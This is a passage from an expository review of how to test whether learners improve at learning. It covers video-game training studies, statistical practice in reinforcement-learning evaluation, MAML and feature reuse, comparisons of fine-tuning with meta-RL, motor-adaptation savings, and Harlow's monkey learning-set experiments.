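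For the orientation task, the researchers fitted each person's eight sessions with a power curve that had a starting level, a final level and a rate. The final level was performance in the last session, so the rate measured how early the improvement came between the first session and the last. At a rate of −1, performance improves in a straight line and 14% of the improvement is complete by the second session, compared with 57% at a rate of 1. For working memory, they fitted a straight line and used its slope as the rate.

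In the first study, 33 people began the games and 25 finished, 14 in the action group and 11 in the control group. Most of the other eight had not kept to the playing schedule. In the second study, 52 of the 69 people recruited finished, 27 in the action group and 25 in the control group. The table gives each difference between the groups in standard deviations, followed in brackets by p, the probability of a difference at least that large if the games had no effect.

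| Study and task | Rate | Starting level | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, orientation | 0.91 (0.041) | 0.95 (0.033) | 0.82 (0.064) |
| First, working memory | 1.85 (0.0002) | 0.39 (0.36) | not fitted |
| Second, orientation | 0.83 (0.005) | 0.02 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.94) |
| Second, working memory | 1.15 (below 0.001) | 0.20 (0.49) | not fitted |

The action group had the higher learning rate in all four comparisons. In the first orientation study, however, it also had the better starting level, and that difference was about as large. Zhang and colleagues take the lack of a significant difference in final level to suggest that the groups ended up equal, but a difference of 0.82 standard deviations among 25 people is poor evidence of equality. The study doesn't show whether the action players learned faster, began ahead or both. A session had 312 trials, so any quick learning in the first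 few minutes would have been counted in the starting level.

The second orientation study gives much clearer evidence, because the two groups matched each other at the start and at the end, and the action group improved earlier. The working-memory results are larger but harder to interpret, because a straight line has no final level. A group heading for a higher final level would have a steeper slope even if both groups closed the same fraction of the distance to their final levels in every session.

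Zhang and colleagues preregistered a plan for the second study to compare each group's learning on a motion task before the games with its learning on the orientation task afterwards. This made sense only if people who learned one task quickly also tended to learn the other quickly, and they didn't. The researchers therefore departed from the plan by comparing the groups on the later tasks alone, as in the first study, and put the planned analysis in a supplement. They acknowledge that nobody can now confirm that the groups would have learned the orientation task equally fast without the games. The comparison relies on random assignment to make the groups similar, which is less certain with small groups and dropouts. On the earlier motion task, the action group learned at the same rate as the control group but started at a better level.

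The groups in the second study also had different expectations, although the testers did not know who had played which game and the volunteers did not know that another group existed. After watching trailers for their games, the action group expected a greater benefit to their mental abilities, by 0.91 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation within either group between a person's expectation and their later learning rate. That counts against expectation as the cause, though groups of about 25 would often miss a moderate correlation.

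The result is consistent with learning to learn, which Kattner and colleagues had also reported after training on a series of perceptual tasks, but it needs independent replication. Bavelier and Green, who both worked on the study, wrote three years later that they knew of no other long intervention study of the question. They think action games improve control of attention, which helps people pick out what matters in a new task once they have some experience with it. But in the study, faster learners did not reliably score higher on a test of attention.

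### Random seeds and the number of runs

Experimenters can train a computer agent again from scratch, which they can't do with a person. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance events in a run, such as the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory moves. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning method, 1,000 times on the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, changing only the seed. Most of the agents scored around −450, and some around −250. The average was about −425, which wasn't typical of either group.

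On another simple task, about one DQN run in twenty failed badly. An experimenter who does ten runs has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing no such failure, and would then overestimate the average performance and underestimate the spread. Estimating the average accurately on this task took about 30 runs. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few when a method occasionally fails.

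Published comparisons usually use only three to ten runs, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). The researchers ran five methods 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games that is meant to measure how quickly agents learn from little data, and allows only two to three hours of play per game. They would have needed 50 to 100 runs to pin down the median score across games. When they compared a method with itself, using 100 fresh runs on each side, the two medians could still differ by 20%.

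The number of runs a comparison needs depends on whether the claim is about one trained agent or the training method. Wang and colleagues tested a network on 300 new gambling machines, and the results can show how fast that network learns. But a second network trained from a different seed might behave differently, so testing one network isn't enough to show that the method generally produces fast learners. To support a claim about the method, the experimenter has to repeat the whole training and count each trained agent as one observation, however many test tasks it plays.

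Both groups of authors recommend reporting intervals rather than bare averages, particularly intervals computed with the *bootstrap*. From n runs, a program draws n at random, allowing repeats, and computes the quantity being estimated. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. To compare speeds, that quantity should be the difference between the two agents' average fitted rates, because the claim is about that difference. Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals are too narrow with only three runs. A bootstrap interval shrinks as runs are added because it expresses uncertainty about an average. To show how much individual agents vary, Patterson and colleagues suggest a *tolerance interval*, which covers a stated share of agents, say 90%, and does not shrink to zero as runs are added.

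The two guides differ over outliers. Agarwal and colleagues favour the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because a few extreme results don't distort it and it needs fewer runs than the median. Patterson and colleagues accept it for summarising many different games. On a single task, they object that it can discard exactly the runs in which a method failed, and their DQN agents occasionally failed on nearly every task they tried. This objection is strong here, because an agent that usually learns fast but sometimes never learns at all should not be described simply as fast. Reporting the ordinary mean alongside the interquartile mean avoids the problem. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) does this, giving standard deviations with the ordinary means and bootstrap intervals with the interquartile means.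 It treats two methods as clearly different when their 95% intervals do not overlap. Intervals can also overlap when there is a real difference, and in that case Agarwal and colleagues advise computing an interval for the difference itself.

### Tuning, step size and reward scale

An agent has settings that someone must choose before training, and whoever proposes a new method tends to try more settings for it than for its rival. This alone can create a lead. Suppose all the settings are equally good, and the measured average for each has a random error of about two points. The best of 100 settings will then appear about five points better than it really is, and the best of five about 2.3 points better, so the more heavily tuned agent gains an advantage of nearly three points.

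Patterson and colleagues recommend at least two stages, one to choose the settings and another, with fresh seeds, to measure performance. This removes the inflation in the score, but the search may still have missed the best settings. They therefore also propose repeating the whole procedure, including the search, and reporting how much the result varies. All the agents being compared need the same tuning budget throughout.

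The step size can change the fitted rate directly. Suppose an agent estimates a lever's average payout by moving its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new result. The expected error shrinks by that fraction each time, so the time constant is about 1/α. With α = 0.01 the agent behaves like the novice in the table of measures, and with α = 0.02 it behaves like the agent with twice the rate, even though only the step size has changed. The larger step also makes the estimate fluctuate about 40% more widely once it has settled. Comparing the two methods over a range of step sizes, for instance in powers of two, shows whether one is faster at its best setting or merely happened to get a larger step.

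Reward scale can hide the same difference. In the simplest methods that adjust a policy directly, each change to the weights is proportional to the step size times the reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying the step size by ten. The scale of the plotted score also matters. Changing from points to percentages stretches the curve vertically without changing the fitted rate, but a nonlinear scale does change it. In the racing game, where each step reduces the value of the finish by one per cent, cutting a lap from 200 steps to 150 raises the reward by 0.09, and cutting it from 150 to 100 raises it by 0.14. If the plot shows reward, the learning of an agent that shortens its laps steadily would therefore appear to accelerate.

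The choice of which score to report can reverse a ranking. Agarwal and colleagues compared two methods, CURL and DER. CURL was ahead in the published results, but its reported score was the highest it reached during training, while the usual practice is to average the scores at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER scored far higher.

### Counting the experience

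Patterson and colleagues advise plotting performance against steps in the environment rather than episodes. In their example, one agent spends 9,999 steps of its first episode exploring a maze and building a model of it, while another finds the goal by chance after 100 steps. The first agent is nearly perfect in the second episode, so a graph that counts episodes makes it look like a far quicker learner, even though it has had about a hundred times as much experience. Rules that cut episodes short also distort comparisons. On the hill-climbing task, a limit of 200 steps made one method look much better and more consistent than a limit of 10,000 did, because it concealed how long the agent could stay stuck.

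Counting steps still leaves out computation, such as the updates an agent makes after each step. Steps are the scarce resource for a robot whose joints wear out, but computing time may be the limit for an agent in a fast simulator. Plotting performance against steps, and again against computing time, will show whether the agent that learns faster by one measure is slower by the other.

Neither graph includes what the agent did before the test, such as the two million pulls Wang and colleagues' network made in training. A claim that the approach saves pulls overall has to count them. If the training saves twenty pulls on each new machine, the network must play 100,000 machines before it has saved as many pulls as its training used.

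## Ruling out knowledge carried over from earlier tasks

An agent may learn a new task faster than another because it carries over knowledge from earlier tasks rather than because it uses feedback better. To find out which, an experimenter has to test both on the same new task, along with other agents that share parts of the faster agent's history.

### The comparison agents

Suppose four racing agents have identical networks but different histories, and each drives ten practice races on a surface new to all of them. The table gives made-up figures for how often they finish.

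| Agent | Earlier training | First race | After ten races | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| One-task | 50,000 races on one surface | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| Multi-task | 50,000 races on many surfaces, aiming at a good average result | 40% | 75% | 35 |
| Meta-trained | 50,000 races on the same surfaces, aiming at a good result after ten races on each | 35% | 90% | 55 |

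The untrained agent shows how quickly this network learns this surface from scratch. If another agent learns faster, an easy surface or a large network can't be the reason, because both agents have those advantages. The cause could still be anything in the other agent's history.

The one-task agent has driven as many races as the multi-task and meta-trained agents and is just as used to the controls and the look of a track, so a lead over it can't come from the amount of practice. But long practice on one task can also slow later learning. An agent that has raced only on dry asphalt may brake so late on ice that it takes longer to learn than an agent that has never driven, and a rival could then beat it without having learned anything useful. The comparison therefore needs the untrained agent as well. In the table, the one-task agent gains exactly as much as the untrained one, so its practice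 gave it a head start but didn't change how much it gained from feedback.

The multi-task agent trained on the same surfaces as the meta-trained one, but its training never measured how much it improved from race to race. If the meta-trained agent gains more, the difference can't come merely from having trained on varied tasks. Here it gains 20 points more. An experimenter who compared it only with the untrained agent would find a 25-point difference and credit all of it to meta-training, although five of those points come from variety.

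Comparison with the multi-task agent tests the value of meta-training, which is slightly different from testing whether an agent has learned to learn. If the multi-task agent also gained 55 points, either both agents would have learned to learn or neither would. Both could have, because according to Ortega and colleagues, training over many tasks pushes any agent with a memory towards using feedback well. A tie between these two agents would therefore be weak evidence either way without results from the untrained and one-task agents.

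### People who learned a series of shape tasks

In three experiments published in 2017, Kattner and colleagues compared the first three of these histories in people. The fourth has no human counterpart, because nobody can adjust a person's brain to minimise the errors left after practice.

In one experiment, volunteers learned four tasks with shapes in a row. They scored at chance on the first trial of every task, so they did not already know the answers, but they learned faster over the series. The broad definition of learning to learn requires this pattern. The pattern does not show why they learned faster, because by the fourth task they had also had more practice.

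The researchers compared three groups to separate the effect of practice from that of variety. In the units of the fitted formula, the rate was 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ for people who had first trained on four varied tasks, 1.59 × 10⁻⁴ for people who had practised just as much on a single task, and 0.529 × 10⁻⁴ for people with no earlier training. Practice on one task was associated with a threefold increase in the rate, and variety with another threefold increase. Without the one-task group, the researchers would have seen a ninefold difference and could not have told how much of it came from practice alone.

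Kattner and colleagues also gave volunteers a task that did not follow the structure the earlier tasks had shared, and they performed worse at first. The volunteers had evidently come to expect that structure, so some of their speed on the ordinary tasks probably came from knowledge of the task family, like agent B's assumption in the lever game that the payout stays put. Such knowledge can speed up learning even when the first answer is no better than chance.

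The evidence that nobody had a head start is weaker than the evidence about rates. The groups were small, and a nonsignificant difference on the first trial does not show that two groups were equal. Suppose twelve people do a task with two possible answers, and earlier tasks have raised their chance of a correct first answer from 50% to 70%. A standard test against chance would fail to detect that increase about three times in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 50 people. Showing that the true figure is within ten percentage points of chance would take about 100, even if exactly half of them answered correctly. A series of tasks helps because it provides several first trials per person, though the first task in the series can't show whether anything carried over.

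If the learning curve is S-shaped, a head start may not show on the first trial, even with hundreds of people, so researchers also need to compare the groups' whole curves.

### How MAML finds its starting weights

Machines make it possible to look further, because an experimenter can hold parts of a trained network fixed and see whether it still learns quickly. The best-known case concerns Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. MAML puts everything it takes from earlier tasks into the weights from which training on a new task starts. It learns those weights in two nested loops, which Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, set out as follows:

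1. Draw a batch of tasks from the family. Each task comes with a support set of examples to learn from and a separate target set to test on.
2. For each task, copy the current starting weights θ and update the copy a few times on the support set. Each update subtracts α times the gradient from the weights, where α is the step size and the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
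3. Measure the loss of each updated copy on its own target set, and add up these losses.
4. Adjust θ so that the total in step 3 would have been smaller. Then discard the copies and start again.

On a new task, only step 2 takes place. The update rule in that step is ordinary gradient descent, and MAML never changes it.

An example with a single weight shows how the starting point alone can raise the gain from feedback. Let the loss be θ² on one task and 4(θ − 10)² on another, so the best weights are 0 and 10. With α = 0.1, one update moves the weight 20% of the way to its best value on the first task and 80% on the second, because the second loss is steeper. Ordinary multi-task training minimises the sum of the two losses before any update, and MAML minimises the sum after one update.

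| Training | Starting weight | Total loss before any update | Total loss after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | 8 | 80 | 41.6 |
| MAML | 2 | 260 | 12.8 |

Multi-task training settles near 10, where mistakes are penalized most. MAML settles near 0, because a single update can cover most of the distance to 10 but hardly any of the distance to 0. MAML does more than three times worse than the multi-task agent on its first attempt but more than three times better after one update, so its advantage can't come from already having good answers. In a real network with thousands of weights, though, MAML could also succeed simply by starting with features that suit every task in the family.

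### Tests for reused features

Raghu and colleagues called these two possibilities rapid learning and feature reuse. The network's internal layers should change substantially on each new task if MAML works by rapid learning, and barely change if it works by feature reuse.

The tests used MiniImageNet, a collection of photographs. In each task, the network gets either one or five labelled photographs from each of five categories and then has to sort new photographs into those categories. Random guessing would score 20%. The network has four layers that extract features and a final layer, the head, that turns those features into answers. Under either explanation, the head has to change from task to task, because the same output might stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. The two explanations differ over the four layers below the head.

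After normal MAML training, Raghu and colleagues held some of those layers fixed while the network adapted to new tasks. Accuracy barely fell.

| Layers held fixed during adaptation | One photograph per category | Five photographs per category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| First three | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| All four | 46.3% | 61.0% |

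With one photograph per category, changing the feature layers raised accuracy by 0.6 points. With five, it raised accuracy by 2.1 points, about a twentieth of the network's margin over guessing. Adapting the layers therefore helped to some extent when there were more photographs to learn from, but nearly all of the performance came from features the network already had.

A second test compared each layer's responses to pictures before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four feature layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. The pattern was the same in a network only 10,000 steps into training, so feature reuse had begun by then.

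They then stopped adapting the lower layers in both training and testing, and called the result ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". On MiniImageNet, ANIL scored 46.7% and 61.5%, close to MAML's figures. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, it scored 96.2% from one example per character, slightly better than MAML's 93.7%.

ANIL also did at least as well as MAML in reinforcement learning. Its average return was −20.1 against MAML's −20.3 when moving a point around a plane, −120.9 against −139.0 when making a simulated animal run at a required speed, and 363 against 170 when making it run in a required direction (higher is better). Each figure averages only three training runs, too few to rely on the last difference. The direction tasks also come in just two versions, forwards and backwards, so there is little need for the network to learn new features for a test.

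An even simpler version, NIL, removes the head at test time. It classifies a new photograph by comparing its features with those of the labelled photographs, without any gradient updates. Raghu and colleagues conclude from it that the quality of the features entirely determines performance on the test tasks. Programmers wrote NIL's rule for using the labelled photographs, so meta-training can't have improved that rule and can only have made the photographs easier to compare.

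Like the species-recognition network with its existing eye and nose detectors, these networks satisfy the broad claim without having learned to reorganise themselves quickly. The finding is limited because the test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, where old features are most likely to fit. On a task that needs new features, a network with fixed lower layers would have no suitable features to reuse.

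### Agents with no training in adaptation

If MAML's success comes from features, ordinary training on many tasks might produce them just as well. Galashov, Sygnowski and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Weighted Policy Learning and Adaptation*, built a reinforcement-learning agent to test how well this approach could work. The agent trains on many tasks together, and no part of its training measures how well it performs after adapting to a new one.

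The agent keeps two things from its earlier tasks. One is a *behaviour prior*, a set of default probabilities for each action in each state, which captures what the tasks have in common. In a set of walking tasks it might capture how to walk. The other is a set of shared features, numbers that describe a state and an action. The agent estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of these features, and only the weights in that sum differ between tasks. On a new task it starts with random weights for the sum and learns them with a standard reinforcement-learning rule. It then chooses actions by

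probability of action a in state s ∝ π₀(a | s) × e^(Q(s, a)/λ)

where π₀ is the behaviour prior, Q is the estimated value and λ sets how much evidence it takes to override the default. Suppose the prior of a racing agent brakes before a bend 90% of the time and accelerates 10% of the time. If practice on a grippy surface shows that accelerating is worth 2λ more, the probability of accelerating rises to 45%. Until there is evidence of that sort, the agent explores by varying sensible driving instead of pressing controls at random.

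This agent matched or outperformed recent meta-reinforcement-learning methods on held-out continuous control tasks, including some with rare rewards. Galashov and colleagues mention a similar result by Fakoor and colleagues, who trained a standard algorithm, TD3, with a recurrent memory on many tasks and matched the leading methods of the time.

The result weakens the assumption that fast adaptation requires meta-learning, but it doesn't show that the agent failed to learn how to learn. Earlier training changed which actions the agent tries and how many numbers it must estimate, so it learns more from the same amount of practice than an untrained agent. But the rule that updates those numbers stayed the same. Someone who counts exploration as part of the learning procedure could say that even the narrow claim is partly true of this agent.

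Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, ran a broader comparison of untrained, multi-task and meta-trained agents. They objected that earlier studies had mostly tested meta-reinforcement learning on variations of one task, such as running with different friction or in the opposite direction. They wanted test tasks that differed more from the training tasks and used camera images as input. Their multi-task agent adapted by *fine-tuning*, which means continuing ordinary training on the new task.

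They chose three meta-learning methods that work in different ways. Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML, also learns starting weights. PEARL summarises the agent's recent experience of a task and feeds the summary to the policy, without changing any weights. RL² relies on the running memory of a recurrent network, like the one Wang and colleagues trained on gambling machines.

The easiest tests used Coinrun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Each agent trained for 100 million steps on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and then had 2 million steps on each of 20 new ones. Over five runs, the fine-tuned multi-task agent improved fastest and reached the highest scores, however many levels it had trained on. Reptile also improved on the new levels, but less. RL² did not improve.

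In the harder tests, a simulated robot arm had to do tasks such as lifting blocks and pushing buttons, and got a reward only for success. The researchers trained agents on ten of eleven tasks and tested them on the one left out, repeating this with five different held-out tasks. With no demonstrations of the new task, fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or an untrained agent. One or two demonstrations helped the untrained agent considerably and the two pretrained ones less, which suggests that pretraining had already given them much of what a demonstration offers. In a third set of tests, on Atari games, fine-tuning again did at least as well as meta-learning.

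These comparisons are good evidence that earlier training helps, and that starting weights from ordinary training can work as well as meta-trained ones. They are less informative about agents that learn through memory. Mandi and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can tell apart from a single image, such as Pong and Breakout. They suspect that PEARL failed because it never had to work out from experience which task it faced, and so never learned to build a useful summary. Wang and colleagues' gambling machines, by contrast, all look the same, so a network trained on them can distinguish them only by their payouts.

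The amount of practice also favoured fine-tuning over RL². Two million steps on one Coinrun level allows about 30 rounds of collecting data and updating the weights, while RL² is meant to adapt within a few attempts. None of the agents had trained for 100 million steps on a single level, so the study lacks the one-task comparison that Kattner and colleagues used to separate the effects of practice from those of variety.

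Multi-task training is not always a strong baseline. In their image-sorting tests, Raghu and colleagues found that it produced worse features than a network with random weights. The way the tasks are set up probably explains the difference from Mandi and colleagues' results. If the same photograph of a frog has to produce output 3 in one task and output 2 in another, a single network trained on both gets contradictory labels. This conflict does not arise for a robot arm in front of a button. Experimenters whose agent beats a multi-task agent should therefore check that the multi-task agent could have done well on its training tasks.

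MAML, Reptile, PEARL and RL² all date from before 2020, and later agents have sometimes done better. Like RL², the 2025 agent Vintix adapts from its recent experience with its weights fixed. It improved on some control tasks it had never trained on, whereas RL² did not improve at all on Coinrun. Mandi and colleagues recommend including a fine-tuned multi-task agent in every comparison, and their recommendation does not depend on how well any particular meta-learning method performs.

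### Relearning a movement

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, an effect movement scientists call *savings*. *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* (Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr, 2006) describes the usual experiment, in which a person learns a response, unlearns it until no trace remains in their behaviour, and learns it again. Often the person moves a cursor to a target while the computer rotates the cursor's path by 30 degrees, so they learn to aim to one side. The experimenter then removes the rotation until the person moves normally again (the *washout*), and brings it back.

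Part of what people learned about a rotation can survive after their behaviour returns to normal, so they can relearn it faster without any change in how they learn. Faster relearning looks like such a change because people make about the same error when the rotation returns as they did at first. Suppose a person's correction is the sum of a fast part and a slow part. After each trial, the fast part keeps 60% of its value and adds 20% of the latest error, while the slow part keeps 99% and adds 2%. A novice starts with both parts at zero. After washout, a returning learner might have +10 degrees in the slow part and −10 in the fast part, which also add up to zero. When the 30-degree rotation appears, both people miss by 30 degrees. On the next trial, the novice corrects by 6.6 degrees and the returning learner by 10.5, though both follow the same rules. The returning learner corrects more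 because the −10 in the fast part shrinks quickly and cancels less of the slow part.

Smith and colleagues report a result from Kojima and colleagues' eye-movement experiments that is consistent with leftover learning. If a period in the dark follows the unlearning, performance can jump as soon as relearning begins. Extra practice under normal conditions can remove the savings. But leftover learning is probably not the whole explanation. In *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning*, Herzfeld, Vaswani and colleagues (2014) note that people still relearn faster after adapting to the opposite disturbance in between, which standard models of learning from errors can't reproduce.

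Two other explanations have dominated the debate. Huang, Haith and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking motor learning and savings in adaptation paradigms*, proposed a memory for successful actions. A movement that has repeatedly hit the target becomes linked with success, and the person retrieves it sooner when the disturbance returns. On this account savings is retrieval, and the person need not have become any better at learning from errors. Herzfeld and colleagues proposed that people become more sensitive to errors they have met before. In their model, the brain's estimate x of the disturbance changes from trial n to the next by

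x(n + 1) = a × x(n) + η × e(n)

where e is the error, a is the fraction the person remembers and η is *error sensitivity*, the counterpart of a machine's step size. Earlier models kept η constant. In theirs it rises for errors of a given size and direction when the next error has the same sign, and falls when the next error has the opposite sign. This would be learning to learn in the narrow sense, since experience changes the size of the update.

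Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which people had no single correction to remember. Three groups of nine people reached for a target while a force pushed their hand one way or the other. The force changed direction rarely for one group, more often for another and very often for the third, but it averaged zero for all three. At intervals everyone met the same test push, and the researchers measured how much it changed the force of the next reach. At first the groups responded alike. Later, the group whose force changed rarely corrected more after the same push, and the group whose force changed very often corrected less. Because the groups made the same errors on the test pushes, a head start can't explain the difference.

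People's sensitivity changed only for familiar errors. In another experiment, the stability of earlier conditions affected people's sensitivity to errors of 0.25 cm, but had no measurable effect on their sensitivity to errors of 2 cm, which they had met less often. In a third, the researchers raised people's sensitivity to one error while lowering their sensitivity to another. Whatever these people had learned about learning applied only to a narrow range of tasks.

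Herzfeld and colleagues then tested savings itself, with groups of ten who all ended by learning a +30-degree rotation.

| Earlier experience | Faster than novices at +30 degrees? |
|---|---|
| +30 degrees, introduced suddenly | Yes |
| +30 degrees, introduced gradually | No |
| −30 degrees, removed suddenly | Yes |
| −30 degrees, removed suddenly after a short wait | No |
| −30 degrees, removed gradually | No |

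People who had practised at −30 degrees had an advantage at +30 degrees, although the movements they had learned were wrong for the new rotation and recalling them could not help. When the −30-degree rotation suddenly vanished, they made the same kind of errors that a +30-degree rotation causes. A short wait or a gradual removal made those errors smaller, and the advantage disappeared. People who had met +30 degrees gradually had practised the right movements without large errors, and they had no advantage either. Both results favour error sensitivity over remembered actions, although with ten people in a group, failing to find an advantage is weak evidence that there was none. *Savings for visuomotor adaptation require prior history of error* (2016) compared the same two theories and also favoured the one based on errors.

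Later experiments raised a different objection, that people relearn faster because they remember a deliberate strategy, such as aiming to the left. *Sensorimotor Learning in Response to Errors in Task Performance* (2022) describes experiments in which people missed targets even though the movement they saw matched the one they expected. They compensated entirely by deliberately changing their aim, and they still relearned faster. Remembering a strategy could also explain some of the results in Herzfeld and colleagues' table, since a person who never notices a gradual rotation has no strategy to remember. It explains the effect of the short wait less well, because people should not forget a strategy in that time.

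Avraham and Ivry (2025), in *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation*, removed strategy from the experiment. Their 236 volunteers moved a cursor with a mouse or trackpad, but in the learning phases the cursor always travelled 15 degrees to one side of the target, wherever the hand went. The volunteers knew this and were told to ignore the cursor and aim straight at the target. Their hands still drifted in the opposite direction, through an automatic correction.

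If repeated errors raise sensitivity, this automatic correction should have been stronger the second time. It was weaker, and *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects* (2021) had found the same. Avraham and Ivry traced the weakening to interference from what people did between the two learning phases. The second correction was no longer weaker when volunteers saw no cursor during washout. Even the first correction was weaker if volunteers had a long spell of normal cursor movement before that learning phase.

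This is a serious problem for error sensitivity as a general explanation of savings. *Experience of After-Effect of Memory Update Reduces Sensitivity to Errors* (2021) adds to the problem with a force experiment in which a consistent series of disturbances did not speed up learning, contrary to the theory's prediction. Neither result refutes Herzfeld and colleagues' finding that people correct more after the same push when conditions have been stable, because the tasks differed and a 15-degree error already produces nearly the fastest automatic correction, which leaves little room for an increase.

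Researchers have not settled whether savings come from recalled actions or greater error sensitivity. *Savings in visuomotor learning are associated with connectivity changes* (2025) still presents these as the two possible explanations. The model in *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (2026) can reproduce savings from either changed aim or increased sensitivity, so a good fit to a relearning curve does not identify the cause.

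Artificial networks show that faster relearning needs neither a strategy nor a change in the learning rule. In *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026) trained 40 recurrent networks to control a simulated arm. The networks learned to reach straight while a force pushed the hand aside, then trained without the force for about three times as long (washout). Their input did not indicate whether the force was on. After washout, the straightness of their reaches differed by only 0.1 mm from what it was before they first experienced the force. When the force returned, their reaches initially strayed less than they had the first time, and their fitted rate of learning was higher.

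Part of what remained after washout was a shift that learning had caused in the networks' activity just before each movement. Pushing the activity further in that direction increased savings, and pushing it back reduced or eliminated them. Larger networks were also more likely to show savings, perhaps because they have more room to keep a trace that does not disturb current performance.

Shahbazi and colleagues then ran the comparison that had been used in people on their networks. Networks that first learned the opposite force, and then went through washout, learned the new force no faster than they had learned the first, and they began with larger errors. Herzfeld and colleagues' volunteers did learn faster after the opposite rotation, so a leftover trace like the one in these networks can't by itself explain their improvement.

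## Testing on new tasks that cannot be solved without feedback

In a relearning experiment, the learner has met the task before, so a leftover memory of it can be mistaken for better learning. A new task avoids this problem, but the learner may still get part of the answer from general knowledge. A stricter test uses tasks whose answers no agent could know in advance. Every agent has to guess on its first attempt, whatever its history, and can improve only by using feedback from earlier attempts.

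### Harlow's 344 problems

Harry Harlow published the founding experiment of this kind in 1949. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews it along with two decades of later work. In the experiment, a monkey sees two objects, pushes one aside, and finds food underneath if it chose correctly. The experimenter then presents the same pair again, sometimes with left and right swapped, and the food stays with the same object. After a fixed number of trials, the experimenter brings out two new objects. Each pair is one problem, and Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 of them.

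The monkeys could only guess on the first trial with a new pair, so their progress showed on the second trial. They chose correctly on 52% of second trials over the first 8 problems, and on more than 90% over the last 112. Suppose a monkey uses the result of the first trial on a fraction u of problems and guesses on the rest. Its second-trial score is then u + (1 − u)/2, so a score of 52% means that it used the first result on 4% of problems, and a score of 90% means that it did so on 80%. The learning curve within each problem rose gradually early on, but on the last problems nearly all the improvement came between the first and second trials.

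The monkeys could not have improved by learning one answer that worked for every problem, because a colour or shape that was right in one could be wrong in the next. They were also not simply getting used to the apparatus, because experimenters usually give monkeys long practice at moving single objects for food before the problems begin. The monkeys therefore met the broad definition of learning to learn, which is improving faster on later tasks than on earlier ones.

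### Keeping the first attempt at chance

The two-object problem works as a test because chance alone decides which object is right. To build a similar test for a machine, an experimenter draws each task's answer at random from equally likely options, independently of everything the agent can observe before it acts. Every fixed policy then has the same expected score on the first attempt.

Experimenters also need to control for signals that arrive during the task. In the lever game, agent C started at chance but still used a stored answer, because the coloured light came on after its first pull. Experimenters can detect this with sham feedback, in which they keep the true answer fixed but decide at random whether each attempt earns a reward. An agent that still finds the answer must be getting information from something other than the reward.

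It also helps to calculate the best score any agent could reach on each trial. On the second trial, this is 100% with two objects but only 20% with ten levers, so a low score on the second trial with ten levers would not indicate poor learning.

A new task can easily reveal its answer without feedback. Medin describes an experiment by Brown and Carr in which the objects for the next problem stood six inches behind the current ones, with the next correct object always behind the current correct one. The monkeys beat chance on the first trial of the new problems. In another experiment, Cross, Fletcher and Harlow put some objects in the monkeys' home cages beforehand. When those objects were always correct in the test, or always incorrect, familiarity revealed the answer and the monkeys again beat chance on the first trial.

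Reusing old problems is even riskier. When other researchers unintentionally repeated 90 problems after a month, young monkeys beat chance on the first trials, although Harlow doubted that his own monkeys would do much better than chance on the first trial of problems they had already solved. Monkeys that Strong had trained thoroughly on 72 pairs were still about 90% correct after gaps of 30 to 210 days. A test therefore needs new objects, and the first-trial score is an easy way to check that the agent doesn't already know the answers.

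### A rule, fewer errors, or higher expectations

Researchers disagreed about what the monkeys had learned. The simplest proposal is that they learned a rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*, which means choosing the same object again if it brought a reward and switching if it did not. An animal that followed this rule perfectly would solve every two-object problem by the second trial.

Harlow himself thought that the monkeys were losing four bad habits. A monkey might keep choosing an object it liked, or prefer the left or right side. It might attribute the reward to the side instead of the object when its first correct choice was consistent with either, or try the other object out of curiosity after a rewarded choice. On his account, the correct response is available from the start and becomes more frequent as these habits weaken. Medin objects that the theory lacks definite assumptions, so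 it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Some of the habits also persist in monkeys that solve new problems efficiently.

In Medin's own theory, the monkey doesn't need an abstract rule. It considers four cues (the two objects and the two sides), predicts how much reward each will bring, and follows the most promising one. The outcome then raises or lowers its expectation for that cue. Over many problems, objects lead to food more reliably than sides do, and because new objects resemble old ones, the monkey comes to expect more reward from both objects in a new pair.

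A simplified version shows why this would help. Suppose the monkey always follows the cue it expects most from and breaks ties at random. A novice expects the same from all four cues, so on the first trial it follows a side half the time. What it learns about that side is useless because the objects change places at random. Averaged over the possible cases, it is correct on 67% of second trials. An experienced monkey expects far more from objects than from sides. It still guesses on the first trial, because its expectations of both objects have risen equally. But it always follows an object, and one result is enough to make it expect more from the correct one, so it scores 100% on second trials even though it revises its expectations in exactly the same way as the novice.

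The simplified novice scores 75% after a win and 58% after a loss, and real monkeys early in training also do better after a win. Later in training, they usually do better after a loss. The simplified version does not reproduce that reversal, but Medin's full computer simulation did, and it made errors much like those of real monkeys. In his account, training changes what the monkey expects more than how it learns. He acknowledged that this new theory still needed testing.

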